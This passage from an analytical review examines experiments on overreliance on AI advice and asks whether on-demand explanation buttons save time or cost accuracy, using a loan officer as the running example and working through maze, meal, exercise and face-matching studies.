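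The first experiment, with 340 people, varied the size of the maze. In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), highlighting the route made no difference to overreliance, presumably because people could solve those themselves. In medium mazes (25 by 25), it made no clear difference either, although the researchers had predicted that it would. In large mazes (50 by 50), where solving the maze alone was hard but following a highlighted route was still easy, people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. In an additional analysis, they were also more accurate overall.

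In later experiments, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow, such as a highlighted route rather than a written list of turns. People also accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI when they earned more for being right, and they put a higher monetary value on explanations in harder mazes.

According to these results, a bank should worry most about hiding an explanation when the task is hard, the explanation is quick to check, and checking it reveals the error. Few explanations, however, are as conclusive as a line through a wall. A loan officer can confirm that an applicant missed two payments last year, but not whether the applicant will repay the loan. The explanation helps the officer catch errors in the facts much more than errors in how the AI weighed them.

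The same reasoning suggests that an extra click will matter more in some tasks than in others. The second it takes is trivial beside the minutes someone might spend solving a large maze. But if an officer is nearly indifferent between checking a rating and accepting it, even a little extra effort could lead them to accept it. The officer also has to guess whether an explanation will be useful before seeing it.

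### Whether explanations add mental effort

The claim about on-demand explanations depends on the assumption that always-on explanations add mental effort and that hiding them removes it. If an explanation makes advice easier to check, it could just as well reduce effort, and hiding it would then make the work more tiring.

In Kornowicz's income experiment, showing all the evidence alongside the AI's probability made people about 16 seconds slower per task but did not raise their reported mental load. Showing the evidence only on request would therefore have had no reported increase in load to prevent.

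The kind of explanation probably matters more for effort than for accuracy. Haag describes a 2023 study by Herm in which people classified medical images. People reported much less mental effort, and performed better, with explanations of why the AI had reached its answer than with explanations of how the whole model worked or of what would have changed the answer. These comparisons were between kinds of explanation, so they don't show whether any kind took less effort than no explanation.

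Haag interprets the difference through cognitive fit theory, which holds that information is easiest to use when its form matches the task. For an officer assessing one application, a list of the features that counted against it fits the task better than a chart of how the AI weighs features across all applications, because the officer has to work out what the chart implies for that applicant.

*Beyond the Black Box*, a paper in *Management Science* by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, uses a mathematical model to argue that explanations can either lower or raise effort. The model describes a person who has limited attention and chooses how to use it. The person doesn't know whether the AI is any good, and an explanation changes their opinion of it.

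The core of the model is a short formula. Suppose the AI is either excellent, so that a "yes" from it is always right, or useless, so that a "yes" contains no information. Let *μ* be the person's probability that the answer is yes before any advice, and *θ* their probability that the AI is excellent after seeing its "yes" and a good explanation. Their new probability that the answer is yes is

*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*μ*.

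For example, an officer might think an applicant has a 30% chance of defaulting before the AI predicts a default. If the officer thinks the AI is equally likely to be excellent or useless (*θ* = 0.5), the officer's estimate rises to 65%. If a good explanation raises *θ* to 0.8, the estimate rises to 86%. At 86% the officer may feel able to stop, but at 65% the application probably needs a closer look. An explanation that makes the AI look unreliable lowers *θ* and leaves the officer with more to investigate.

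Boyacı and colleagues find that a low level of explainability reduces mental effort without changing accuracy or reliance. Higher levels improve accuracy because people follow wrong advice less often, although they also reject correct advice more often. Higher levels can also increase effort and total processing time when people are short of time, the task is complex and they already doubt the AI.

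If the model is right, putting explanations behind a button may not reduce effort. Hiding a brief explanation that used to reassure people might increase their effort without changing any decisions. The officers most likely to press the button are those with doubts about a difficult case, and they may also find a detailed explanation the most tiring. These predictions are deduced from assumptions about how people think, so they need testing.

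### How much of the explanation people read

The possible time saving depends on whether people read an explanation that is always shown. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to study trust in AI and assumed that participants would read the explanations. Many did not, so the researchers reanalysed the data to find out why.

In one study, 283 participants each predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, they made a first choice from a table of data, then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some participants saw only its suggestion. The rest also saw which data had mattered most to the suggestion, highlighted in the table, shown in a bar chart or described in a text.

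In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside one explanation, and 87% of those who saw it did not comply. That figure somewhat overstates how much participants neglected the explanations, because the instruction appeared on the easiest case. Everyone had chosen correctly and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read further.

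Participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. People seem to look at explanations mainly when the advice surprises them, which is also when they would be likely to press a "why?" button. They may already consult permanent explanations only when needed. If so, a button changes less than it appears to.

Skimming the explanations still took time. Compared with participants who had no explanation, those who saw highlighting took 1.9 times as long to make their final choice, those who saw the bar chart 3.2 times as long, and those who saw the text 4.0 times as long. Spillner and colleagues collected the bar chart and text data in a second round with a different AI, so the larger ratios may partly reflect other differences between the rounds. Participants had also committed to an answer before seeing the explanation, which probably affected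 how they read it.

All three formats contained the same kind of information, so a bank that wants faster decisions could replace a paragraph of explanation with highlighting on the application itself, instead of hiding the panel. That might save more time than putting the paragraph behind a button, and nobody would have to decide whether to ask for an explanation.

The extra time did not clearly help people tell good advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with participants' first choice, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Text and bar chart explanations made switching more likely. People without AI experience who read a text switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%). These subgroup figures come from a small part of the data and are only suggestive.

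### How much time a button can save

Suppose that reading an explanation takes *t* seconds and that officers read a share *q* of the permanent panels. The panels then add an average of

*q* × *t* seconds per loan.

If *m* is the time spent deciding whether to ask, *c* the time it takes to press the button and wait, and *r* the request rate, the button adds

*m* + *r* × (*c* + *t*) seconds per loan.

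Suppose reading an explanation takes 10 seconds, clicking the button to see it takes 1 second, and deciding whether to click takes half a second. If officers ask for explanations on 15% of loans, the button adds 0.5 + 0.15 × 11 = 2.15 seconds per loan. If they used to read 40% of the permanent panels, the panel added 4 seconds per loan, so switching to the button saves about three minutes over 100 loans. If they used to read only 15%, the panel added 1.5 seconds per loan, so switching adds about one minute.

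In the second case, officers read as many explanations with the button as without it. The button then makes them slower, whatever the other numbers are, because they also have to decide and click. So the button saves time only if officers read fewer explanations than before, or if the always-on panel slows down even those who ignore it, for example by pushing the application further down the screen.

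### How many errors it can let through

Any time saved comes mostly from reading less, so the effect on accuracy depends on whether the skipped explanations would have changed a decision. In another illustrative example, the AI is wrong on 10 loans out of 100, and reading the explanation would expose 4 of those errors. The officer otherwise follows the AI. If the officer reads 40% of the always-visible explanations, spread evenly over the loans, they catch 1.6 errors on average. If they open 20% of the hidden ones, they catch 0.8, so hiding the explanations leads to 0.8 more wrong decisions per 100 loans.

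With the timings from the previous example, opening 20% of the explanations adds 2.7 seconds per loan, compared with 4 seconds for the permanent panel. The bank saves 130 seconds over the 100 loans, which is less than three minutes of an officer's time for each additional wrong decision. For most loans, that would be far too little time saved to justify the extra errors.

Few experiments could detect a loss of this size. An ordinary significance test would need almost 20,000 independent decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, and the button could easily pass a non-inferiority test with a three-point margin.

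The loss could be smaller if officers choose well which explanations to open. If they still open 20% of all explanations but 40% of those that would expose an error, they catch the same 1.6 errors as with the permanent panel, and the bank still saves time. This is the best argument for the button, but it holds only if wrong ratings look suspicious. The behavior of Spillner's participants suggests that officers would open an explanation when a rating contradicts their own view, but seldom when they have made the same mistake as the AI.

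Hiding explanations behind a button can make the officer slightly more accurate if the explanations are persuasive even when the rating is wrong. Suppose that reading all 100 explanations would expose 4 errors but also persuade the officer to accept 5 wrong ratings that they would otherwise have rejected. If the explanations they read are spread evenly across the loans, the permanent panel adds 0.4 wrong decisions per 100 loans and the button adds 0.2.

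## Meal choices with the AI's advice behind a button

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran the best-known experiment with an on-demand button, reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They put an AI's help behind a button to make people think harder, which is almost the opposite of the aim in the claim. They think people rarely judge each explanation on its content, and instead follow the AI according to a general impression of its competence, which leaves them exposed when it makes a mistake. The participants who spent so little time on explanations in the study by Spillner and colleagues behaved largely in line with this view.

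Buçinca and her co-authors took from medicine the idea of a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think it through, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis. They regarded the button as a light version because people who ask for advice should be more inclined to read the explanation properly. They also cited evidence that people may resist unsolicited advice when it contradicts their first idea.

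### What the button revealed

Participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavor, picking both from lists of about ten. Random guessing would identify the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised on the plate and suggested four replacements for the worst one. Its explanation gave the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity for each replacement. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing an ingredient already low in carbohydrate. A careful participant could catch this error by comparing the photograph with the list.

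There were six conditions:

- **No AI:** only the photograph and the two lists.
- **Explanation:** the suggestions and explanation on screen from the start.
- **Uncertainty:** the same, plus the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure.
- **On demand:** a button labelled "See AI's suggestion".
- **Update:** the participant answered alone, then saw the AI's help and could change the answer.
- **Wait:** the AI's help appeared after a 30-second message that it was processing the image.

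Pressing the button revealed the suggestions and the explanation together, exactly as the explanation condition displayed them. The comparison between the two conditions is fair because the content was identical and only the display differed, but it tests the effect of hiding the advice as well as the explanation.

The analysis covered 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person used two randomly chosen designs and judged 12 scored meals with each. The AI was wrong on three meals in each set of 12.

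### Better with wrong advice, no better overall

Buçinca and colleagues pooled the explanation and uncertainty conditions as always-on designs, and the on-demand, update and wait conditions as forcing designs.

| Measure | No AI | Always-on designs | Forcing designs | Significant difference between always-on and forcing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole swap right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% | No |
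| Whole swap right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% | Yes |
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% | No |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% | Yes |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly chose | – | 64% | 48% | Yes |
| "I found this task difficult" (1–5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 | No |
| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 | Yes |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 | No |

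When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people using the forcing designs followed it less often and found the right one more than three times as often. They still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Over all the meals, the forcing designs made no significant difference to accuracy.

The published averages suggest that the forcing designs' gain of 19 points on meals where the AI was wrong was nearly cancelled out by a loss of about five points on meals where it was right, which were three times as common. The loss is estimated from the averages for all meals and for wrong-advice meals. When the advice was right, people removed the correct ingredient on roughly 72% of meals with the always-on designs and 67% with the forcing designs, though these figures are approximate because the published averages are adjusted and rounded. For the whole swap, the loss seems to have been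 slightly larger than the gain.

People with the always-on designs scored 35%, while copying the AI's top suggestion every time would have scored 75%. By the same arithmetic, about six in ten of their mistakes came on meals where the AI was right, so overreliance wasn't the main source of error. A design that makes people warier of advice doesn't prevent those mistakes and may add to them.

The result also does not show that accuracy was unharmed. For accuracy on the whole swap, a rough 90% interval runs from seven points worse with the forcing designs than with the always-on designs to three points better, which would fail a non-inferiority test with a three-point margin.

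### The missing figures for the button

The main finding combines three forcing designs, only one of which put the AI's advice behind a button. Buçinca and colleagues did not publish separate figures for that design. They reported only that the three designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure.

The experiment was too small to reliably detect modest differences between the forcing designs. The number of decisions in the analysis implies that about 44 people used each design, and each person saw three wrong suggestions. Even if all the decisions were independent, the experiment needed a difference of roughly 15 percentage points between two forcing designs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The pooled advantage in finding the right ingredient was only 19 points, so the button could have accounted for much of it or very little.

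Decision times and request rates are also missing. A pooled decision time would not have shown the button's effect, because the wait condition added as much as 30 seconds to each meal choice.

The best evidence on effort is the difficulty rating participants gave after each block of meals. Ratings were almost identical for the two kinds of design, so making people think harder did not make the task feel harder or easier. However, a single rating for a whole block could easily miss small effects.

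Buçinca and colleagues nevertheless describe a trade-off, in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. *Accepting AI's suggestions is harder when you think*, in Communications of the ACM, reported this more strongly, quoting Buçinca as saying that participants disliked the interventions. The pooled ratings were milder, as people found the forcing designs more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them.

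The stronger evidence for a trade-off is correlational. When the AI was wrong, people who rated the task as more difficult found the right ingredient more often, and people who liked and trusted the system more found it less often. These correlations could equally reflect the designs or differences between careful and careless participants.

The researchers also split participants by need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of correct whole swaps from 2% to 11% among high scorers. Among low scorers, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant, though both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient. The high scorers, who gained more, were also the only group that liked the forcing designs significantly less than the always-on ones.

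### Can one button add effort and save it?

Buçinca and colleagues used on-demand access to add effort, whereas the claim is that it saves effort. De Jong (2026) describes this conflict in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, writing that organisations adopt AI to speed up decisions and reduce cognitive load, but designs that make people reflect do the opposite.

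The same button could save effort on easy cases and add it on hard ones. Suppose a loan officer saves three seconds on each routine loan by leaving the panel closed, and spends ten extra seconds on each difficult one. With 80 routine loans and 20 difficult ones, the officer's day gets 40 seconds shorter. With 75 and 25, it gets 25 seconds longer. Either outcome might be a good use of the officer's time, but only the first fits the claim that the button saves time.

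There is a more basic reason to doubt that a "why?" button would have the effect Buçinca and colleagues wanted. Their button hid the suggestion as well as the explanation, and the hidden suggestion was probably the main reason participants had to think for themselves. Until they pressed the button, they had no answer to accept and had to start by looking at the meal. An officer who can already see "high risk" can submit that answer without thinking.

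Some of the protection may have come from people not seeing the AI's wrong suggestions, rather than from thinking harder. On the meals where the AI was wrong, people without AI removed the right ingredient 49% of the time, against 8% for people with always-on help. If button users had skipped the suggestion on 46% of those meals and otherwise behaved like the always-on group, they would have reached the pooled figure of 27% without reading anything more carefully. They would also have missed a lot of good advice. Skipped suggestions can't explain the results in the update and wait conditions, where the suggestion appeared without a request, but nobody can rule out this explanation for the button without knowing how often people pressed it.

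Jessica Hullman (2022), in *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, suggests that the effect of cognitive forcing functions mostly measures how much attention improves decisions, which makes it a useful baseline for judging more elaborate designs. If a "why?" button improved an officer's decisions, an experimenter would still need to check whether an ordinary pause worked just as well.

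Forcing designs don't always work either. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulation in AI conversations, reports that three such designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence (n = 373), particularly among people low in need for cognition.

### Showing part of the explanation

A gentler way to make people think is to leave the advice visible and show only part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

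Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations.

In one respect these experiments are closer to the claim than the meal experiment is, because participants always saw the advice. But they couldn't ask for the rest of a partial explanation, so the results don't show what people would do with a button. Still, an officer who leaves the panel closed is in the same position as the participants given no explanation, who accepted more wrong suggestions than any other group.

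That drawback is probably greater here than for loans, because people can check a suggested path or a corrected sentence themselves, as they could check the highlighted routes in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues.

The experiments also cast doubt on the idea that people will save their effort for hard cases. According to de Jong, participants engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to work out the answer themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. If loan officers use a "why?" button in the same way, they will open the panel on loans they mostly understand and accept the rating on loans that confuse them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with brain recordings, people were worst at resisting wrong advice when their workload was high, so officers most need a check on the loans that confuse them.

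### Letting software choose the kind of help

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggested reserving forcing for the small share of cases where it would improve the decision most. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system based on a similar idea. In reinforcement learning, software learns which actions earn the highest score. The offline kind learns from records of past decisions instead of experimenting on users.

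For each case, the software chose one of four types of help: none, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help on demand, where a click again revealed the recommendation and explanation together. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues wrote that they included help on demand partly because the meal experiment had shown that it reduces overreliance, but the pooled result doesn't establish that.

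Participants chose which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, such as a cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. An exercise expert had decided which set was better. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but irrelevant, for example that running would give the cook the most intense exercise.

The researchers first gave 142 people different types of help more or less at random and recorded their answers. From these records, the software estimated a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each type of help *a* in each situation *s*. In the version that aimed for accurate decisions, every recorded answer adjusted the value by

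*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*(*r* − *Q*(*s*, *a*)),

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* is the size of the step. The value moves toward the share of right answers that people gave with that type of help in that situation. The software then picks the type with the highest value.

Five things defined a situation: the person's need for cognition, the issue that decided the case (such as safety), the person's record on that issue, their score on three opening questions, and whether the AI's advice was right. These produce 64 situations and 256 values to estimate from about 3,400 decisions, or only around 13 decisions per value.

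The resulting rule still worked well when Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tested it in experiments with 316 and 964 people. In both, people with a high or low need for cognition were more accurate with it than with a recommendation and explanation on every case. Some groups were also more accurate than the AI alone. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time, against 71% for the AI, and in the second, those with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time, against 73%.

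But the software had advance information about whether the AI was right, and it mostly displayed correct advice and hid incorrect advice. No real system has this information, and the researchers acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic. A bank's system would have to rely on its own confidence estimates instead, so it would still display mistakes with high confidence estimates.

For people with a low need for cognition, the software often chose on-demand help when the AI was wrong, as if it were the same as no help. The researchers suspected that these people weren't clicking the button, and the records from the first 142 participants supported this. People with a low need for cognition clicked in 21% of the cases where help was on demand, compared with 52% for people with a high one.

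So for many people, the button mainly hid the advice. This supports the suspicion that button users in the meal experiment avoided some wrong suggestions by never seeing them. It is also a drawback of on-demand advice in ordinary use, where most advice is right and people who don't ask for it lose the benefit.

Request rates for a "why?" button could be quite different from those for a button that reveals the advice. An officer who has already seen the rating has less to gain from clicking, so would probably click less often. But if the differences between people in the meal study carry over, the button could save time for some officers and waste it for others.

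No participant in either experiment had on-demand help for every case, so the experiments give no accuracy figure for on-demand help alone. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues did not report decision times. In the larger experiment, participants' ratings of how mentally demanding the task was did not differ significantly among the six ways of providing help.

The larger experiment also suggests that more thinking does not always mean fewer errors. Among people with a low need for cognition, those who saw explanations without recommendations learned more about exercise than those who saw both, which suggests that they were thinking harder. But they also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people may engage with a misleading explanation and find it plausible.

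## Face matching with advice or similarity scores on request

The published results of the meal experiment don't include how often people pressed the button or how well they did when they didn't press it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) gives both figures for a simpler task. Participants saw two photographs of men's faces side by side and decided whether they showed the same man (a match) or two different men (a mismatch). Border officers make much the same decision when they compare a traveller with a passport photo.

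The advice was the real output of Facenet, a freely available face recognition model, and was right on 92.5% of pairs. The participants were members of the public living in Germany, and the best tenth earned a bonus. Participants knew the AI could be wrong but not how often. Kokje and her co-authors preregistered all three experiments, filing their plans publicly in advance.

| Experiment | Participants | On screen from the start | What stayed hidden | What revealed it |
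|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 80 | The faces | The AI's advice | A key press |
| 1b | 77 | The faces and the AI's advice | A similarity score | A key press |
| 2 | 86 | The faces | The AI's advice | A first answer that contradicted the AI |

In every experiment, the same people also judged other pairs with everything on screen from the start.

### Advice on request

In Experiment 1a, each participant judged 80 face pairs with the AI's answer always visible and 80 with it hidden unless they pressed a key to see it. Participants pressed the key on 26.5% of the pairs where the answer was hidden. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

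However, the AI's correct and incorrect answers had opposite effects. The percentages below, calculated from the published statistical model, are for a typical person judging a typical pair.

| Design | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice always visible | 96% | 69% |
| Advice on request, requested | 97% | 62% |
| Advice on request, not requested | 94% | 81% |

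When the AI was wrong, people who hadn't looked at its answer did significantly better than people who had. Those who asked to see the answer did no better than those who always saw it, and possibly worse. The button therefore seems to have protected people by keeping wrong answers out of sight rather than by making people read the AI's advice more critically. The button in the meal experiment was suspected of working the same way, and here the request rates support that explanation.

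Some of the gap must come from self-selection, since people presumably skip the advice when they feel sure. The model adjusts for how hard each pair is in general but not for how hard a particular person found it.

Comparing all the decisions in each design avoids this problem. By the model's estimates, the button lowered accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points when the AI was right and raised it by about 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. The AI was right so often that these two effects nearly cancel out. Over 100 pairs, people lose about 0.6 correct decisions and gain about 0.5. The gain on wrong advice was not statistically significant by itself, partly because each person saw only six such pairs per design.

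### A similarity score on request

Experiment 1b is closer to the claim about on-demand explanations because participants could always see the advice ("match" or "mismatch"), just as the loan officer can always see "high risk". A similarity score appeared with the advice for half the pairs, and participants had to press a key to see it for the other half.

Whether the score counts as an explanation is debatable. Facenet calculates a distance between two faces, from 0 to 1, and classifies the pair as a mismatch if the distance is above 0.40. The similarity score is one minus that distance, written as a percentage, so a pair that scores above 60% is a match. Participants learned this rule beforehand, so they could tell that a "match" with a score of 62% was a close call, unlike one with a score of 95%.

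In a narrow sense, the score is the whole reason for the advice, because Facenet produces the advice by comparing the score with the cut-off. But the score doesn't show which parts of the faces looked alike, so it gives a person nothing to check against the photographs. The loan officer's equivalent would be a button that reveals "risk score 63, and anything above 60 is high risk" without mentioning the missed payments.

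The conference abstract *AI-augmented decision-making in one-to-one face matching*, by Kokje, Lermer and Gaube, calls the hidden information explanations. The published article calls it a similarity rating and says that it did not really explain the decision. The score is probably best understood as something like a confidence figure. If so, Experiment 1b is a good test of moving information behind a button but a weak test of hiding reasons.

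Even so, someone who distrusted scores near 60% could have caught some of the AI's mistakes. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a companion paper by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), used the same AI and collections of faces, and found that the scores for the AI's wrong answers clustered around the cut-off.

People don't seem to have used the scores that way. One experiment in the companion paper, with 75 people, compared advice alone with advice plus an always-visible score. The score raised accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, about the same as the average gain from explanations in Haag's meta-analysis. All of the improvement came on pairs where the AI was right, and the score made no significant difference when the AI was wrong.

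People may also find the scores hard to relate to what they see. In another face-matching study, *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), people's own similarity ratings correlated only moderately with a computer's, at 0.54 for matching pairs and 0.43 for mismatched ones.

Experiment 1b found no significant difference in accuracy between the two designs. Hiding the score was unlikely to cause a large loss in accuracy, because the score adds only about one point.

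### Who pressed the key, and when

Participants in Experiment 1b requested the similarity score on 12.6% of pairs, less than half the rate at which participants in Experiment 1a requested advice. A lower rate is to be expected, since participants in Experiment 1b had already seen the AI's answer.

People made requests on 12.0% of pairs when the advice was right and 19.9% when it was wrong. This is mildly encouraging for the "why?" button, but people still didn't ask on four out of five pairs where the AI was wrong. Because the AI was so seldom wrong, only about 92 of roughly 780 requests concerned wrong advice, so a request was weak evidence that the advice was wrong.

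People who requested the score followed the advice less often than people who always saw the score. In Experiment 1a, by contrast, people who requested advice followed it more often. Kokje and colleagues have a convincing explanation for this reversal. People ask for advice when they can't decide, so they tend to accept it. They ask for a score when they already doubt the advice, and a percentage does little to change their minds.

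Their doubts were usually misplaced, simply because the AI was usually right. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct answer were 30% lower for people who requested the score than for people who always saw it. For a typical person judging a typical pair of faces, the chance of a correct answer was about 94% with the score on request and 95% with the score always shown.

On pairs where the AI was wrong, people who requested the score had the highest average accuracy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The statistical model, which adjusts for the difficulty of each pair, puts their accuracy slightly below that of people who always saw the score. Kokje and colleagues' claim in the abstract that on-demand scores reduced overreliance is therefore stronger than the results justify.

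They also describe the scores as "not just unhelpful but actually detrimental", partly because people who requested scores did worse than people who requested advice. That also goes too far, because someone who doubts correct advice is likely both to press the key and to answer wrongly, whatever the score is. In the companion paper's comparison, people had no choice about seeing the score, and it had a small benefit.

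Timing may still have a real effect. Kokje and her co-authors suggest that a score shown with the advice reassures people before they start to doubt it, while a later score cannot undo doubts they already have. If so, putting a reassuring explanation behind a button would make people more skeptical of both good and bad advice.

People who ask for an explanation are not always skeptical, though. Kokje and her co-authors contrast their result with Papenkordt's *Navigating Transparency* (2024), in which people classified objects with an AI's help. Those who requested explanations followed the AI more, so they rejected correct advice less often but did not accept wrong advice any less often. Papenkordt's explanations described features in words and included a certainty figure, so they could persuade people in more ways than a percentage alone.

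### How large a loss the data allow

Neither experiment found a significant difference in overall accuracy. Kokje and colleagues did not report a non-inferiority test, which would show how large a loss of accuracy the data can rule out, but their figures for Experiment 1a are enough to estimate this roughly.

They compared the designs using odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. For instance, 95% accuracy is odds of 19 to 1. The odds ratio for on-demand advice against always-visible advice was 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.05. The best estimate is that the button cut the odds of a right answer by 7%, but the true effect could plausibly range from an 18% cut to a 5% increase.

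With the advice always visible, the odds of a correct answer were 18.15, or an accuracy of 18.15/19.15, about 94.8%. At the lower end of the interval, the odds fall to 18.15 × 0.82 = 14.88, and accuracy to about 93.7%. The largest plausible loss on a typical pair is therefore about 1.1 percentage points.

The same odds ratio lowers accuracy more on harder pairs. If people judge a pair correctly half the time, their odds of being correct are 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.82 gives an accuracy of 0.82/1.82, or about 45%.

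| Accuracy with advice always visible | Accuracy at the lower end of the interval | Loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 94.8% | 93.7% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 88.1% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 76.6% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 45.1% | 4.9 |

All of these figures are model estimates for a typical person and face pair. The actual shares of correct answers are lower, because a few very hard pairs reduce the average more than easy pairs can raise it. In Experiment 2, for example, the model's estimate for the most accurate design is about 97%, but participants answered correctly 93.2% of the time. A rough correction for differences between people and between pairs puts average accuracy in Experiment 1a at about 89% and the largest plausible loss at about 1.5 points.

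On-demand advice would therefore pass a non-inferiority test for this set of faces with a margin of three percentage points, but not with a margin of one. The 90% interval normally used in such tests is slightly narrower but gives the same results. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because the model assumes that the button affects everyone equally.

Harder cases matter more for a bank, because loan officers can't predict who will repay anywhere near as reliably as these participants could match faces. At 80% accuracy, the possible loss already exceeds three points. Experiment 1a provides very little direct evidence about cases that difficult. According to the model, only two or three of its 160 pairs were ones that a typical person would get right half the time or less. The task was easy by design, with clear, closely cropped photographs taken minutes apart.

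The 45% figure depends on the assumption that the button changes the odds by the same proportion on hard cases as on easy ones, which may not be true. *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) found that harder pairs made people less accurate and less able to tell whether the AI's suggestion was right. People who can't judge the advice might gain more from seeing it every time if the AI is accurate, and lose more if it isn't. The true loss on hard cases could therefore be larger or smaller than five points.

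The same calculation is less exact for Experiment 1b. The article gives separate odds ratios for pairs on which people didn't request the score (1.06) and pairs on which they did (0.73), both compared with an always-visible score. Their average, weighted by how often each case occurred, is about 1.01, which is practically no difference. The experiment had almost as many decisions as Experiment 1a, so the interval should be about as wide. Accuracy could still be two or three percentage points lower on pairs that people get right half the time.

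### Advice only after a disagreement

In Experiment 2, the software controlled when people saw the advice. The 86 participants judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with always-visible advice, and 40 in a third design where they answered first. In that design, the AI's answer appeared only if it differed from theirs, and they could then change their answer. Otherwise they moved on to the next pair. A loan officer working this way would see the "high risk" rating only after trying to approve the loan.

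On average, the AI's answer appeared on about 15 of every 100 pairs. It was right on about ten of those, and participants switched to it on six of those ten. It was wrong on the other five or six, and participants kept their own correct answer on all but about one of them. On about two other pairs, participants made the same mistake as the AI, and no advice appeared.

With the third design, people made 6.8 wrong decisions per 100 pairs, compared with 7.7 when the advice was always visible. The difference was not significant, but people in both designs were significantly more accurate than without AI. With the third design, they were also slightly more accurate than the AI alone (93.2% against 92.5%).

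Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying or withholding advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. That fits Experiment 1a reasonably well but not Experiment 2, where participants rejected correct advice less often than when it was always visible (4.0% of all decisions against 5.6%). They also accepted fewer of the wrong answers they saw. But when the mistakes they shared with the AI are included, they wrongly agreed with it on 2.8% of pairs, compared with 2.1% when advice was always visible.

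The "why?" button also can't help when the officer and the AI make the same mistake, because the officer has no reason to press it. Always showing the advice can't help either, but always showing the explanation sometimes might, if it exposes the error.

In Experiment 2, always-visible advice multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.87, so removing it would cut the odds by almost half. In Experiment 1a, putting the advice behind a button cut the odds by 7%, and at worst by about 18%, even though people looked at only about a quarter of the AI's answers. The comparison is rough because the experiments had different participants, but it suggests that people mostly asked for advice when they needed it.

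It is less clear that people can judge when they need an explanation. Someone comparing two faces can feel unsure of the answer, and that feeling is a fairly good cue to ask for advice. In Experiment 1b, the cue to ask for an explanation was disagreement with the AI, which was much less useful because the AI was usually right.

### Effort and time

The main outcomes in all three experiments were accuracy and agreement with the AI, and Experiment 2 also included some confidence ratings. The article reports neither decision times nor ratings of mental effort, and mentions response time only as a reason for excluding people who averaged less than a second per pair. Experiment 1b included the comparison needed to test whether a button saves effort and time, but the published results address only accuracy.

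Without decision times, the accuracy results are also harder to interpret, because people can improve their accuracy by taking longer. *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, by Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues, found that people became less accurate under time pressure, which ranged from ten seconds per pair to two. Participants in the experiments by Kokje and her co-authors worked at their own pace, so they could have kept their accuracy up in one design by spending longer on each pair, and the published figures would not show it.

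In the companion paper, participants rated the difficulty of the task after each block of pairs, and Kokje and colleagues found that an always-visible score did not change those ratings. The score does not seem to have made the task feel harder, so hiding it would probably have saved little reported effort.

Showing scores only on request probably couldn't save much time either, since a percentage takes only a glance to read. Suppose that reading the score, deciding whether to ask for it and pressing the key each take half a second. Someone who reads every score when it is always visible would spend half a second per pair on scores. If they instead had to decide on every pair and asked for the score on 12.6% of them, they would spend about 0.63 seconds per pair on average, so having to ask would make them slower.

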